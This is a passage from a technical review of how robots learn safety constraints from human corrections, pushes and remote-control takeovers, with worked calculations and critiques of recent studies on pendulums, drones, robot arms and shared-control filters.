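In the simplest test by Xie and colleagues, a motor must swing a pendulum upright without breaking a hidden rule, 0.6 × angle + 1 × speed ≤ 3. The robot is given the form of the rule, θ₁ × angle + θ₂ × speed ≤ 3, and has to learn θ₁ and θ₂. Each may lie anywhere between −6 and 2, so the candidates fill a square with an area of 64. The robot's starting guess is the middle of the square, (−2, −2), which permits every positive angle and speed.

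Suppose the pendulum is about to reach an angle of 1 radian at 2.2 radians per second. The hidden rule gives 0.6 + 2.2 = 2.8, which is close to the limit, so the user signals "slower".

The robot has already chosen the best plan for (−2, −2), so for that candidate the pull of the task and the pull of the constraint on the motor balance exactly. "Slower" therefore implies that the constraint should pull towards lower speeds at least as strongly as it does now. Its pull is proportional to θ₂/(3 − θ₁ − 2.2θ₂), which is −2/9.4 for the current candidate. The candidates that survive are those with

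θ₂/(3 − θ₁ − 2.2θ₂) ≥ −2/9.4, or more simply θ₂ ≥ 0.4θ₁ − 1.2

This line passes through the center of the square, (−2, −2), so it removes half of the area. The timing test removes another 2.6 units, which contain the candidates that would already forbid the pendulum's state (those with θ₁ + 2.2θ₂ ≥ 3). One correction from the user has reduced the area from 64 units to 29.4, and the remaining region still contains the right answer, (0.6, 1).

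The number of corrections has a limit because the set keeps shrinking while the right answers stay in it. Xie and colleagues state that each correction leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/r of the set, where r is the number of parameters. With two parameters, that is half. Suppose the user would accept any pair within 0.02 of the true one. Those pairs form a disc with an area of π × 0.02² = 0.00126, and correct feedback never removes any of it. After 15 corrections, at most 64/2¹⁵ = 0.00195 remains. After 16 it would be 0.00098, which is smaller than the disc, so the robot must have found an acceptable pair by then. In general, the limit is

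K = ln(τᵣρ^r/V₀) / ln(1 − 1/r), rounded up

where V₀ is the initial volume, ρ is the radius of the acceptable ball and τᵣ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in r dimensions. The paper prints 17.28 for the pendulum because its calculation leaves out the factor π.

A correction can remove slightly less than half of the remaining candidates. If they form a triangle, a cut through the centre parallel to one side can leave 5/9 of the area. At that rate, the limit would be 19 corrections. Over 50 runs with computer-generated corrections, the robot needed 12 on average.

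### How the limit grows

The formula gives much larger numbers when the constraint has more parameters:

| Test | Parameters | Limit from the formula | Corrections needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, simulated corrections | 2 | 16 | 12 on average |
| Two-joint arm among obstacles, simulated corrections | 5 | 69 | 25–30 |
| Drone game, human players | 20 | about 1,200 | 15.7 on average in successful games |

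The figure of 1,200 is calculated by assuming that the acceptable weights fill a ball of radius 10, in a box where each weight ranges from −80 to 100. With 20 parameters, each correction is only guaranteed to remove 5% of the candidates. So the theory shows that teaching will end, but it does not explain why the players needed so few corrections. They stopped once the drone flew well, which can happen long before the robot has determined the whole constraint.

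Xie and colleagues also compared their method with one that treats the size and direction of each correction as the exact gradient to match. On the pendulum, that method needed 240 corrections on average, twenty times as many as theirs. Much of the gap may come from its low learning rate. The researchers used Adam, a standard optimiser, with a learning rate of 0.02, which typically changes each parameter by about 0.02 per update. At that rate, if the method started from the same point as theirs, it would need about 150 corrections to move θ₂ from −2 to 1, however informative the corrections were.

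### When no candidate fits

If the right constraint lies outside the initial box, the corrections keep pushing the robot's choice in the same direction until it reaches the edge. Xie and colleagues prove that the remaining set then shrinks to zero volume on the edge of the box. When their program runs out of allowed corrections, it therefore checks whether the robot's current choice lies within a small distance of the edge. If so, it reports that the box probably does not contain the right constraint. In a pendulum test, they restricted both numbers to between −1 and 0.8, which excludes the true value of 1 for θ₂. The program stopped with a warning after seven corrections.

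This warning is valuable because a robot that settles on the nearest wrong constraint without one may appear to have learned correctly. However, a correct answer near the edge of the box would also trigger it. A more serious problem is that the proof assumes some list of numbers outside the box would express the rule. If the rule depends on something the features omit, such as whether the cup is full, no such list exists and the proof does not apply. And with 20 parameters, a check that waits for hundreds of corrections would come too late to be useful.

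A softer response, from research on cost weights, is for the robot to learn less from a push that its known features explain badly. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) have the robot estimate how well those features explain each push. This limits the damage from a misunderstood push, but the robot still doesn't learn what the person objected to. For a safety constraint, an explicit warning seems better, because the person then knows to add a feature or use another channel.

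Cutting can also permanently remove the right candidate if a correction is mistaken. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) adapts the approach to allow for false feedback, but its method learns rewards rather than constraints, using comparisons between motions.

### Tests with people

Fifteen students who were new to the study tried Xie and colleagues' method in two simulated games, playing each one ten times. They taught a drone to fly through a narrow gate in one game and a robot arm to pass its gripper through a slot in the other. The players could see the gate and the slot, but the robot was not given their exact size or position. Players corrected the robot with keys such as "left" and "up", and could reset it if it broke the safety rule. A drone game succeeded if the drone reached its targets six times in a row without a collision. A game failed if the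 player gave up or made more than 25 corrections.

The same people then taught a real arm by pushing it. The arm had to pour at least 50 g of water into a sink while carrying a watering pot past it, but the program didn't have the sink's exact position. As soon as someone touched the arm, its motors went slack so that the person could move it, and the program took the gripper's displacement as the direction of the correction. The pot's nozzle stayed sealed during teaching. Each person taught the arm five times, with up to 15 corrections each time.

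| Task | Success rate | Corrections per success |
|---|---|---|
| Drone through a gate (keyboard) | 89.3% ± 7.7% | 15.7 ± 10.6 |
| Simulated arm through a slot (keyboard) | 89.3% ± 11.2% | 16.5 ± 6.1 |
| Real arm pouring water (pushes) | 84.0% ± 16.7% | 6.88 ± 3.26 |

In one pouring session, the arm spilled water after two corrections. After three, it poured into the sink, but at a height and angle the user disliked, and after five the user was satisfied. Xie and colleagues suggest that pouring needed fewer corrections because the task tolerated more variation and because people judge a real arm's motion better than one on a screen. They attribute the lower success rate partly to noisy signals and partly to users' caution around the hardware.

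These numbers are encouraging for a method that requires so little from its users. However, they include only the corrections in successful attempts, and the participants tried no other teaching method for comparison. The pouring criterion is also a weak measure of safety because it measures only how much water reached the sink, so an arm could pass while spilling some elsewhere.

### The gate with only a top edge

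After the drone game, Xie and colleagues plotted the constraint the players had taught, averaged over what the drone had learned. The learned boundary matched the top edge of the gate but did not resemble the real gate at the bottom edge.

The layout of the game explains this. All three targets were higher than the gate, so the drone was always climbing when it reached the gate and tended to hit the top, where players corrected it. It never came near the bottom edge, so players had no reason to make corrections that would have removed the candidates that were inaccurate at that edge. If a new target were below the gate, the drone could fly into the bottom of the frame.

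The lower part of the gate is therefore a large missed violation. The test flights, which had a success rate of 89%, could not expose it because they used the same high targets as the lessons.

The coffee arm would have the same problem. If it always carried cups from a shelf on the left, the user would push it away from the laptop's left side, and the robot would learn little about the right side until it fetched a cup from there. Corrections take little effort because people respond only to errors the robot makes, but this also limits what the robot can learn. Xie and colleagues recommend varying the tasks during teaching so that corrections arrive along the whole boundary. At home, that would mean sending the arm past the laptop from several directions with an empty cup before letting it carry a full one.

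### What the moment of a correction reveals

Both approaches learn mainly from what the person does to the robot. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) also use the seconds before the person steps in. They analysed 876 corrections from 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects, and could interrupt it to show it a better path.

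Each correction is turned into many small comparisons. After the interruption, each point on the corrected path should be better than the matching point on the path the robot had planned. Before the interruption, each moment should be slightly worse than the one before it, on the assumption that people step in after watching the robot's behaviour get worse. A neural network learns to give every state a value that agrees with these comparisons.

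Since nobody can directly observe what a person values, the researchers tested the network on two substitutes. It had to infer where the person wanted the object to go, scored so that zero is a perfect match, and predict how many seconds remained before the person would step in. In the runs used to choose between models, comparisons from after the interruption were better for inferring the goal (a score of 0.07 against 0.16), while those from before it were better for predicting the interruption (an average error of 0.94 seconds against 1.18). A model that combined both did about as well as the better one on each test, and nearly as well for people whose corrections it had not seen.

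The form of the value function mattered even more. Replacing the network with a simple weighted sum of features worsened the best goal score from 0.07 to 1.57. The features differ from those of Losey and colleagues, but the result suggests that a few weights may be too simple to capture why people intervene.

For safety constraints, the timing of a correction is the more interesting part because it bears on where the boundary lies. Xie and colleagues infer from it only that the plan was still safe when the person intervened. Wang and Fitzgerald add that the robot was steadily approaching something the person would not accept. A robot that could predict an interruption a second ahead might slow down before anyone had to touch it. This is still only a possibility, because the data concern where to put objects rather than what to keep away from, and the researchers have not yet used the learned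 values to control a robot.

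## How reliable people's corrections are

Methods that learn from corrections usually assume that people can tell when the robot is about to make a mistake, that they step in only then, and that they weigh the precision of their corrections against the physical effort. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested all three assumptions. Sixty people each watched a robot arm place shapes into holes of the matching colour in 64 trials, and pushed the arm when they thought it needed help. The robot's errors were wrong or missed holes, not safety violations, so the results apply to safety constraints only by analogy.

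For half of the participants, the robot planned to succeed in 25% of trials, and for the other half in 75%. Each half was split into three groups of ten, and each group saw a different style of motion. Predictable motion took a short, efficient path. Legible motion exaggerated the path so that observers could recognise the target early, and illegible motion headed towards other targets first.

The researchers told participants that the robot was learning from them and that they would earn more if it succeeded more often. In fact, it followed a script and everyone received the maximum payment. This may have affected the results, because someone whose robot still fails three times in four after dozens of corrections may teach differently from someone whose robot improves. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviewed 20 papers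 and found that people often believe a scripted robot is learning and adapt their teaching to it.

### When people step in

People corrected the competent robot earlier than the incompetent one, although Wang and her co-authors had expected them to trust it more and correct it later. With predictable motion, people stepped in when the competent robot had 14% of its path left, compared with 5% for the incompetent one. With legible motion, the figures were 16% and 4%. The competent robot had also strayed less from the correct goal when people intervened, by about a third of a standard deviation. The researchers suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. Their tests treated about 1,950 corrections from only 60 people as independent, which probably overstates the statistical significance.

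If the effect is real, when someone intervenes depends partly on how well the robot has been working. A user might let a clumsy arm get closer to the laptop before pushing it away, and a program that infers the boundary from that push would set the boundary too close to the laptop.

People also step in for reasons unrelated to danger. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) analysed how eight people supervised simulated robots in three manipulation tasks. The robot's individual actions were about as good just before an intervention as at other times, but interventions tended to follow a period in which progress had stalled or reversed. A supervisor who watches for stalls could therefore miss a robot carrying a cup over a laptop, because the task is progressing smoothly. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) found that the timing of a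 correction helped a program infer where the person wanted the robot to go, but added little when the program had to learn precise task constraints.

### Missed and needless corrections

Wang and colleagues report that people left 11.3% of the incompetent robot's failures uncorrected, compared with 2.8% of the competent one's (p < 0.0001). People also needlessly corrected 9.8% of the competent robot's successes, compared with 2.0% of the incompetent one's (p = 0.017). Wang and colleagues had predicted the opposite in both cases.

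These rates cannot be right as labelled. The incompetent robot planned 1,440 failures across all its trials. If people had missed 11.3% of them, the uncorrected trials would have included about 162 failures and at most 480 successes. Failures would then make up at least a quarter of the uncorrected trials, but the paper gives that share as 4.1%.

The numbers do fit if the paper has swapped the labels, so that 11.3% and 2.8% are the shares of uncorrected trials that were failures, and 4.1% and 7.1% are the shares of failures that people missed. Combining those rates with the number of corrections listed in the appendix gives these counts:

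| | Incompetent robot | Competent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Planned failures | 1,440 | 480 |
| Failures left uncorrected | 59 (4.1%) | 34 (7.1%) |
| Planned successes | 480 | 1,440 |
| Successes needlessly corrected | 30 (6.3%) | 93 (6.5%) |
| All uncorrected trials | 509 | 1,381 |
| Failures among uncorrected trials | 11.6% | 2.5% |

The last row differs slightly from the published figures because the paper averages over participants.

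On this reading, the paper's first prediction was right: people missed a larger share of the competent robot's failures (p = 0.022). Needless corrections were about equally common with both robots. The difference in missed failures shrinks with experience. Without each person's first eight trials, the miss rates are 4.0% for the competent robot and 3.1% for the incompetent one, and the difference is no longer significant.

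People may also have seemed stricter with the competent robot because about 17% of their corrections to it were needless, compared with 2% for the incompetent robot. A needless correction interrupts a robot that is heading for the right place, so it lowers the average error at the moment of intervention.

### Silence as approval

Some learning methods treat the absence of a correction as approval. Based on the counts above, 59 of the 509 "safe" labels collected this way would be false with the incompetent robot, compared with 34 of 1,381 with the competent one. A missing correction is a less reliable sign of safety with the incompetent robot because it had three times as many failures, even though people missed a smaller share of them.

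More generally, suppose a fraction f of runs are failures, people miss a fraction m of them, and they needlessly correct a fraction n of the successes. The share of uncorrected runs that are failures is then

f·m / (f·m + (1 − f)(1 − n))

For the competent robot, f = 0.25, m = 0.071 and n = 0.065, so the share is 2.5%. If the supervisor looks away, m is 1 and n is 0, so silence carries no information and the share is f, or 25%.

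A missed correction does more harm than a needless one. Wang and her co-authors point out that a missed correction can teach the robot that a failure was correct, whereas a needless one still shows it acceptable behaviour. When the robot is learning a safety constraint, a missed correction may cause it to miss a violation, and a needless one may add an unnecessary restriction.

It is better to treat a supervisor's silence as uncertain evidence of safety. If a passage has a 50% chance of being unsafe, then at the competent robot's rates, one uncorrected run through it lowers that chance to 7%. A second lowers it to 0.6% if the supervisor's misses are independent. Often they aren't, because someone who hasn't noticed the laptop will miss the danger every time. Repeated silence from one person should therefore count for less than it does in this calculation.

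A learner can also model when people step in. In the user study for *MILE* (2025), people intervened about 30–40% of the time, and its model predicted their interventions better than a baseline that always predicted no intervention.

### Effort says little about precision

Wang and her co-authors measured precision by how close the gripper was to the correct position and angle at the end of a correction, and effort by the torque the person applied over time. Precision and effort were positively correlated in all six groups, which the researchers take as support for the third assumption. But the correlations ranged from 0.01 to 0.18. Even the highest explains only about 3% of the variation in ranks, and only two of the six are clearly distinguishable from zero.

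A hard push is poor evidence that a person made the correction carefully, which favours methods that use only the correction's direction. However, the direction can also be unreliable. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people's corrective actions were worse than the actions in human demonstrations of the same tasks.

### Pushes the robot cannot explain

People sometimes push the robot for a reason that none of its features captures. Suppose the coffee arm has a feature for the cup's height but none for its tilt. When the user straightens the cup, the push also moves it slightly up or down, so the ordinary update changes the weight on height.

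To reduce this problem, the confidence estimate in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* compares each push with the gentlest one that would have changed the known features by the same amount. If the person pushed much harder than that, they were probably trying to change something else. The robot's confidence is

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

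where u is the actual push, u\* is the gentlest equivalent, k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is a constant.

Suppose k = 2, λ = 1 and a person pushes with 5 units of force, made up of 4.8 units downwards and 1.4 sideways. The gentlest push with the same effect on height is 4.8 units downwards, so β = 1/(25 − 23.04) = 0.51. If the push is instead 1.4 units downwards and 4.8 sideways, β = 1/(25 − 1.96) = 0.043, so height is a much less plausible explanation for the push.

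The robot uses β and the size of the change in the features to estimate the probability p that a known feature explains the push. The researchers calibrated this estimate with pushes from 12 people whom they had told what to correct. The robot multiplies its usual update by p. In the earlier laptop example, a push raised the weight from 0.4 to 0.8, but with p = 0.1 the weight would rise only to 0.44.

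Bobu and colleagues tested the method with another 12 people, who corrected a seven-joint arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. In the half of the tasks where the robot had no feature for the problem, scaling the updates kept its motion significantly closer to the desired one than learning fully from every push, and participants noticed less unintended learning. When the robot had the right feature, the two methods performed about equally well.

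The paper suggests that when confidence is low for every available explanation of a push, a collaborating robot could stop and ask, while an assistive robot could ignore the push and carry on. Stopping to ask is clearly better when a safety violation is possible.

The robot can also be confident in the wrong explanation. In a related test, 12 people demonstrated how to keep a cup away from their bodies, but the robot had no feature for distance from a person. Some of their paths also avoided a laptop, and from one of these the robot confidently inferred that avoiding the laptop was the goal. A robot that learned this rule could carry the cup too close to the person if someone moved the laptop. Demonstrations with the laptop in different places would help separate the two explanations.

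### Updating one feature at a time

A push can also change a feature that the person did not mean to change. For example, someone who pushes the robot to lower a cup may also tilt the cup. If the robot has weights for both height and tilt, the ordinary update then changes both.

Losey and colleagues tried a simple alternative in which the robot scales the features to the same range and updates only the weight on the one that changed most. If a push changes height by 0.30 and tilt by 0.08, the robot updates only the weight on height. The person can correct the tilt with another push.

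Twelve people tried both rules on a real arm. In one task, only the weight on height was wrong, and in the other, the weights on height and tilt were both wrong. Updating one feature at a time led to fewer changes in the wrong direction in both tasks, and participants felt less need to undo what the robot had learned. When both weights were wrong, this rule also brought the final weights closer to the correct ones. When only the height weight was wrong, it preserved the correct tilt weight better but learned the height weight less accurately. The two rules did not differ significantly in the force or time people needed. The researchers told participants which rule was in use, which may have influenced the ratings.

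The rule seems useful when several things need correcting, but it relies on the intended change being the largest. If a user nudges the cup away from the laptop and accidentally tilts it a lot, the robot learns only about tilt. The robot should show the user which feature it has changed before saving a new safety constraint.

### Making corrections more reliable

Legible motion, which makes the robot's target obvious and so should make errors easier to foresee, did not significantly improve people's accuracy in the study by Wang and her co-authors, although groups of ten could easily have missed a modest benefit. Legible motion also exaggerates the robot's path, so the planner must keep the arm from coming too close to a person or a laptop.

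The authors also suggest that a competent robot might occasionally make deliberate, low-stakes mistakes to reduce needless corrections. This suggestion is based on the rates that appear to be mislabelled, and deliberate mistakes near people or hot drinks would be a poor idea in any case.

Asking for confirmation is more promising. The robot could ask "Was that all right?" after each of its first few runs, when people are still learning what to expect, and whenever an uncorrected path enters an area nobody has approved. It should also ask after a push it cannot explain. It should ask selectively, because in the earlier study of human co-workers, volunteered feedback was more informative about safety than requested feedback.

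The robot should also record when the supervisor was watching. Suppose people had looked away during a fifth of the competent robot's 1,920 trials. All 96 failures in those 384 trials would have gone uncorrected, along with about 27 in the other trials. That would make about 123 false "safe" labels instead of 34. If the robot had recorded when people were watching, the program could discard the unwatched trials, leaving only the 27 false labels from the watched ones. A camera could estimate where the supervisor is looking, or the supervisor could hold down a button while watching. Neither method would be perfect, since people can look at a robot without paying attention to it.

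## Demonstrating and taking over by remote control

Hand guidance and pushes both put a person within reach of the arm. Remote control suits cases where nobody should be that close, for example because the arm holds a blade or a hot load, or where the arm is in another building. It also lets people teach things they can't teach by touch. In the coffee study, participants judged distances from a motionless arm. With remote control, an operator in the next room could drive the arm at full speed towards a dummy in a chair and stop it where it starts to look too close.

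### What the operator loses

An operator using an ordinary joystick can't feel the resistance of a jammed drawer, and a camera shows only part of the scene. In *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control*, Zhang and Tron (2026) had an operator fly a simulated drone using only the picture from its own camera. Their program built its safety constraints from the central part of the same picture, so neither the operator nor the program could detect an obstacle behind the drone. On a robot arm, the elbow is the part most likely to be out of view, so the operator may not see that it is in danger and won't know to take over.

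A force-feedback device returns some of the missing information by pushing on the operator's hand. It can reproduce contact forces or warn of a hazard before contact. Zhang and Tron compute the warning from the command that a safety filter would have chosen:

F = k · (u_safe − u_operator)

If the operator commands an acceleration of 1.0 m/s² towards a wall and the filter would allow only 0.4 m/s², the handle pushes back with a force proportional to the difference, 0.6 m/s². This force is only advisory, since the drone still carries out the operator's command.

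A virtual fixture is stricter. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a constraint that keeps the robot's motion within a set region of the workspace, much as a ruler guides a pencil. Fixtures make remote driving easier, but someone has to define the region beforehand. They can also cause errors in a program that infers constraints from detours. If a fixture forces the operator to steer around an empty corner of the table, the program may infer that the operator considers the corner dangerous.

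### Turning a takeover into labels

The operator doesn't have to drive all the time, because the robot can also learn from takeovers. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) build on an earlier method that treats the states in a short window before a takeover as bad and the states in uninterrupted stretches as good. They also assume that the supervisor drives without errors. For a safety constraint, this means labelling the window "unsafe" and everything else "safe". The two sets can then train a barrier in the same way as the safe and near-dangerous states from hand guidance.

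Takeovers are useful because they supply examples where the safety boundary is likely to be. *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction* (2026) reports that installers' takeovers concentrated the data on critical moments, such as an unstable suction grip, a loss of clearance during transport or a part jamming during insertion.

But the labels can be wrong both before and after the takeover. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people tend to step in when progress stalls, so a place where the arm is merely making no progress may be labeled unsafe. After the takeover, the supervisor often has to steer the robot out of danger first, and the states it passes through on the way are labeled safe. *ROVE* (2026), which deals with humanoid robots, cites evidence that a mismatch at takeover can also make the robot jump abruptly. A program that labels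 everything the supervisor does as safe would include the jump.

Leaving the first moments of the supervisor's driving unlabelled is a sensible precaution. *Physical AI* (2026) also recommends recording what triggered each takeover, what the robot proposed, what it did and what the correction was for. A program could use this record to separate takeovers made for safety from those prompted by slow progress.

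### What a late takeover does to the boundary

Suppose an arm moves towards a glass tank at 0.5 m/s, and the supervisor becomes alarmed when it is 1 m away. If the supervisor takes 0.8 s to react, the arm travels another 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 m before the takeover, which happens 0.6 m from the tank. A program that sets the boundary at 0.6 m will let the arm come 0.4 m closer than the supervisor wanted.

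Marking a window before the takeover as unsafe fixes this only if the window has the right length:

| Window | Marked unsafe | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.60–0.85 m | Treats 0.85–1.00 m as safe (missed violation) |
| 0.8 s | 0.60–1.00 m | Matches the supervisor's limit |
| 2.0 s | 0.60–1.60 m | Forbids 1.00–1.60 m (needless restriction) |

The error also depends on speed. At 0.2 m/s, the arm moves only 16 cm during the same reaction time. Video lag adds to the error, because the supervisor reacts to where the arm was. At 0.5 m/s, a lag of 0.3 s adds another 15 cm. The program should therefore record the arm's speed and the video lag, and move each mark back by the distance the arm covered during the lag and reaction time combined. A short test could measure the supervisor's usual reaction time.

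When the supervisor backs the arm away from the tank, from 0.60 m to 1.00 m, the arm passes through the stretch that the program has just marked as unsafe, this time with a "safe" label. The two labels contradict each other if the constraint depends only on position. They are compatible if the state includes velocity, since an arm 0.8 m from the tank may be unsafe when approaching and safe when retreating.

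Reaction time is only part of the delay. In Zhu and colleagues' sessions, supervisors sometimes saw a mistake developing but waited to see whether the robot would recover, and sometimes they took over too late to prevent a crash. The researchers model a supervisor who adds up the robot's recent errors and steps in when the total exceeds a tolerance, which is higher when the supervisor is distracted or trusts the robot more. Afterwards, the supervisor reports roughly how tolerant they were.

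Suppose the tolerance is 2 when the supervisor is attentive and 5 when distracted. A stretch that made the distracted supervisor step in has a total above 5, and one that the attentive supervisor let pass has a total of at most 2, so the first is worse. But if the attentive supervisor took over during one stretch and the distracted supervisor let another pass, the program can't rank them, because the first total could be anything above 2 and the second anything up to 5. The program learns only from pairs it can rank, and from these it estimates a cost for each state and action instead of assigning equal blame across the whole window.

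This method led to fewer crashes than methods that ignored the delay, both in simulated driving and with a simulated humanoid. It relies on people knowing how late they were, which Zhu and colleagues think people can judge only roughly in hindsight.

In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026), supervisors instead judge motions that the robot has not yet made. The robot keeps displaying its predicted motion during a takeover. When the operator inspects the latest prediction and hands back control, that prediction counts as accepted, and earlier predictions from the same takeover can serve as negative examples. The arm's travel during the operator's reaction time no longer shifts the label. However, if the prediction becomes acceptable after two seconds and the operator lets go after five, the program may treat several good predictions as rejected.

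### Imitating, preferring or avoiding takeovers

Many methods use takeovers to train the robot's behaviour directly, without learning an explicit constraint. The simplest ones train the robot to copy the operator. HG-DAgger, a standard method of this kind, adds the operator's actions to the robot's demonstrations, but the robot may learn to recover from mistakes without learning to avoid them. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a robot that veers off its path until the operator stops it just short of a tree. The robot learns not to hit trees but doesn't learn to stay on the path.

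Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, treat a takeover as a preference. At each moment of the takeover, their program stores both the operator's action and the action the robot wanted to take. Training then moves the robot's behaviour towards the first and away from the second, while the robot also earns a reward for completing the task. They tested this on a real arm, with an operator who took over through a 3D mouse. The table gives the success rates without human help after training:

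| Method | Use of takeovers | Press a bell | Push a ball | Move a sandbag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Copies the operator | 64% | 26% | 12% |
| HIL-SERL | Adds them to trial-and-error data | 98% | 36% | 16% |
| SILRI | Combines trial and error with copying | 100% | 46% | 66% |
| OHP-RL | Prefers the operator's action | 100% | 70% | 68% |

These figures measure task success, not compliance with a safety constraint. A further test with the sandbag is more informative about safety. The operator only moved the arm out of unsafe regions, as someone worried about an accident might, and did not steer it back towards a good path. SILRI's success rate fell from 66% to 30%, and OHP-RL's from 68% to 52%. *Physical AI* likewise distinguishes protective withdrawals from demonstrations of how to recover the task. A robot that copies withdrawals learns to withdraw, but doesn't learn how to complete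 the task.

OHP-RL has a different problem as a way to teach safety. The program estimates how much each action is worth for completing the task, and gives the operator's preference less weight when the robot's own action seems better. The target weight is

β = 1 / (1 + e^−(Q_operator − Q_robot))

where Q is the estimated value. If the operator's action is worth 0.9 and the robot's 0.3, β is 0.65. If the values are the other way round, it is 0.35. Now suppose the operator takes over to keep the cup away from the laptop, and the program expects the direct route to succeed more often. It will discount the takeover precisely because the unsafe route is good for the task. This is the same weakness as a penalty that a large enough reward can outweigh.

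Teegavarapu and colleagues also treat takeovers as guidance rather than perfect examples. Their method, Q-OIL, gives the robot a bonus for the operator's actions. With ordinary training, the bonus would also raise the value of whatever led to the takeover, so the robot could learn to provoke one. To stop the bonus from spreading back to earlier states, they keep a separate estimate of the task's value. Success rates were 10–50% higher than those of competing methods.

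The remaining option is to learn to avoid takeovers. In one simulation in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026), this was a lunar lander's only goal, and a supervisor stopped it whenever it descended too fast near the ground. The lander learned to stay away from the ground altogether. The paper's method, RIFT, also penalises the robot for departing from its earlier behaviour, which already includes a rough way of landing.

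RIFT worked much better when takeovers came late. With no delay, the lander that only avoided takeovers succeeded in 62% of attempts, compared with 99% for RIFT. With a delay of 32 simulation steps, its success rate fell to 1%, while RIFT's stayed at 99%. The simulator normally runs at 50 steps per second, so that delay is 0.64 s, a little less than the reaction time in the tank example.

RIFT also kept its 99% success rate when the supervisor missed 80% of the steps that called for a takeover. This is less impressive than it sounds because the supervisor was a program that missed steps at random, so it still had an 89% chance of reacting at least once in ten bad steps. A person's misses are often not independent.

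The hovering lander has not really made a mistake if the aim is to teach a safety constraint. A safe set should allow many behaviours, including doing nothing, and the task can be specified separately. Learning to avoid takeovers is therefore the closest of these approaches to learning a constraint, but it covers only the dangers that supervisors react to. When Pronovost and colleagues used a supervisor that reacted only to the lander's horizontal motion, RIFT's failures were crashes into the ground. A fall in takeovers can hide such problems, and *Physical AI* warns that the fall is not necessarily an improvement if failures increase.

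### Editing the force that warns the operator

People also differ in how they want a robot to intervene. One operator may want an early, firm push near pedestrians and only a slight one near a wall. Zhang and Tron's method, from July 2026, lets users express this by editing a recording:

1. The operator drives the robot with standard settings while the program records the flight and the forces on the handle.
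2. The operator replays the flight, sees the camera picture and feels the forces again.
3. At a few moments, the operator makes the force stronger or weaker. Its direction stays the same.
4. The program fills in the moments between the edits with a smooth curve, which returns to the original force where there are no edits nearby.
5. It adjusts the barrier's settings until the computed forces match the edited ones as closely as possible.

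The drone responds to commands for acceleration, so the barrier condition has two settings, k₁ and k₂:

d²h/dt² ≥ −k₁·h − k₂·dh/dt

Suppose the drone approaches a wall at a steady 1 m/s and is 1.5 m outside the minimum distance, so h = 1.5 and dh/dt = −1. With k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 2, the right-hand side is −1.5 + 2 = 0.5. A safety filter would brake at 0.5 m/s², and the operator feels a force proportional to that deceleration.

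If the operator doubles the force to 1.0, the program can match it by either raising k₂ to 2.5 or lowering k₁ to 2/3. The choice affects where the warning starts. At this speed, the force begins 2 m outside the minimum distance with the original settings, 2.5 m with the first change and 3 m with the second. One edit isn't enough to tell which change the operator would prefer, so the recording needs edits at several distances or speeds.

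In a test with one simulated flight, learning separate settings for different kinds of object reduced the mean squared error between the computed and desired forces by 23%, from 1.88 to 1.45. Most of the error remained, even though the researchers measured it on the training samples. They attribute the remaining error to edits that varied from moment to moment, which a few fixed settings cannot reproduce.

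They also tried the method on a small real drone among three obstacles. The operator asked for a stronger force near one obstacle, a weaker force near another and no force near the third, and the learned forces followed this pattern. This result is qualitative because the operator could not fly exactly the same path before and after learning. Zhang and Tron left a comprehensive user study, including how much effort the editing takes, to future work.

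The method personalises the warning but does not teach the drone a new boundary. The minimum distance stays as the engineers set it, even around the obstacle that no longer produces a force. Since the drone follows the operator's commands, it can still hit that obstacle, now without a warning. An interface for editing forces should probably not let users reduce a safety warning to zero.

### Filters that adjust the operator's commands

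A filter can also change the command itself. This is particularly useful when the robot combines the operator's input with its own suggestion, because mixing two safe commands can produce an unsafe one, as with the averaged actions in SECURE. Guler and colleagues therefore apply a barrier condition after mixing the commands, when their program computes the joint angles.

Ten people used virtual reality to steer a simulated seven-joint arm that put cubes in a basket. They tried three versions of the program, each with and without the robot's suggestions: one that ignored obstacles, one that penalised closeness to them and one with the barrier. Collisions tended to be lowest with the barrier and no suggestions. When the robot made suggestions, the barrier reduced collisions. Some participants preferred control without any assistance, and others preferred suggestions combined with the barrier.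 A combined score for workload, control, assistance and safety showed no significant differences, which is not surprising with ten people. In automatic tests, the arm still touched obstacles briefly even with the barrier, because the program works in discrete steps and approximates the constraint.

The best evidence on how such filters feel to the person in control comes from car racing. Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, had 83 people drive in a realistic simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. A neural network estimated how much room the car could still keep from the track's edges and the other car if it did its best from that moment on. The researchers compared two filters that used this estimate:

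- **A last-resort filter** did nothing until the estimate reached zero, then took over completely.
- **A smooth filter** allowed the estimate to fall by at most 30% per control step and looked for the permitted command closest to the driver's.

Each person drove for five minutes without help, ten minutes with one of the filters or no filter, and another five minutes without help. For the middle session, the researchers told everyone only that they might receive assistance.

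The smooth filter brought failures close to zero. Drivers using it left the track significantly less often and had significantly fewer failures overall than unassisted drivers. It did not significantly reduce collisions with the other car, and it was not significantly safer than the last-resort filter.

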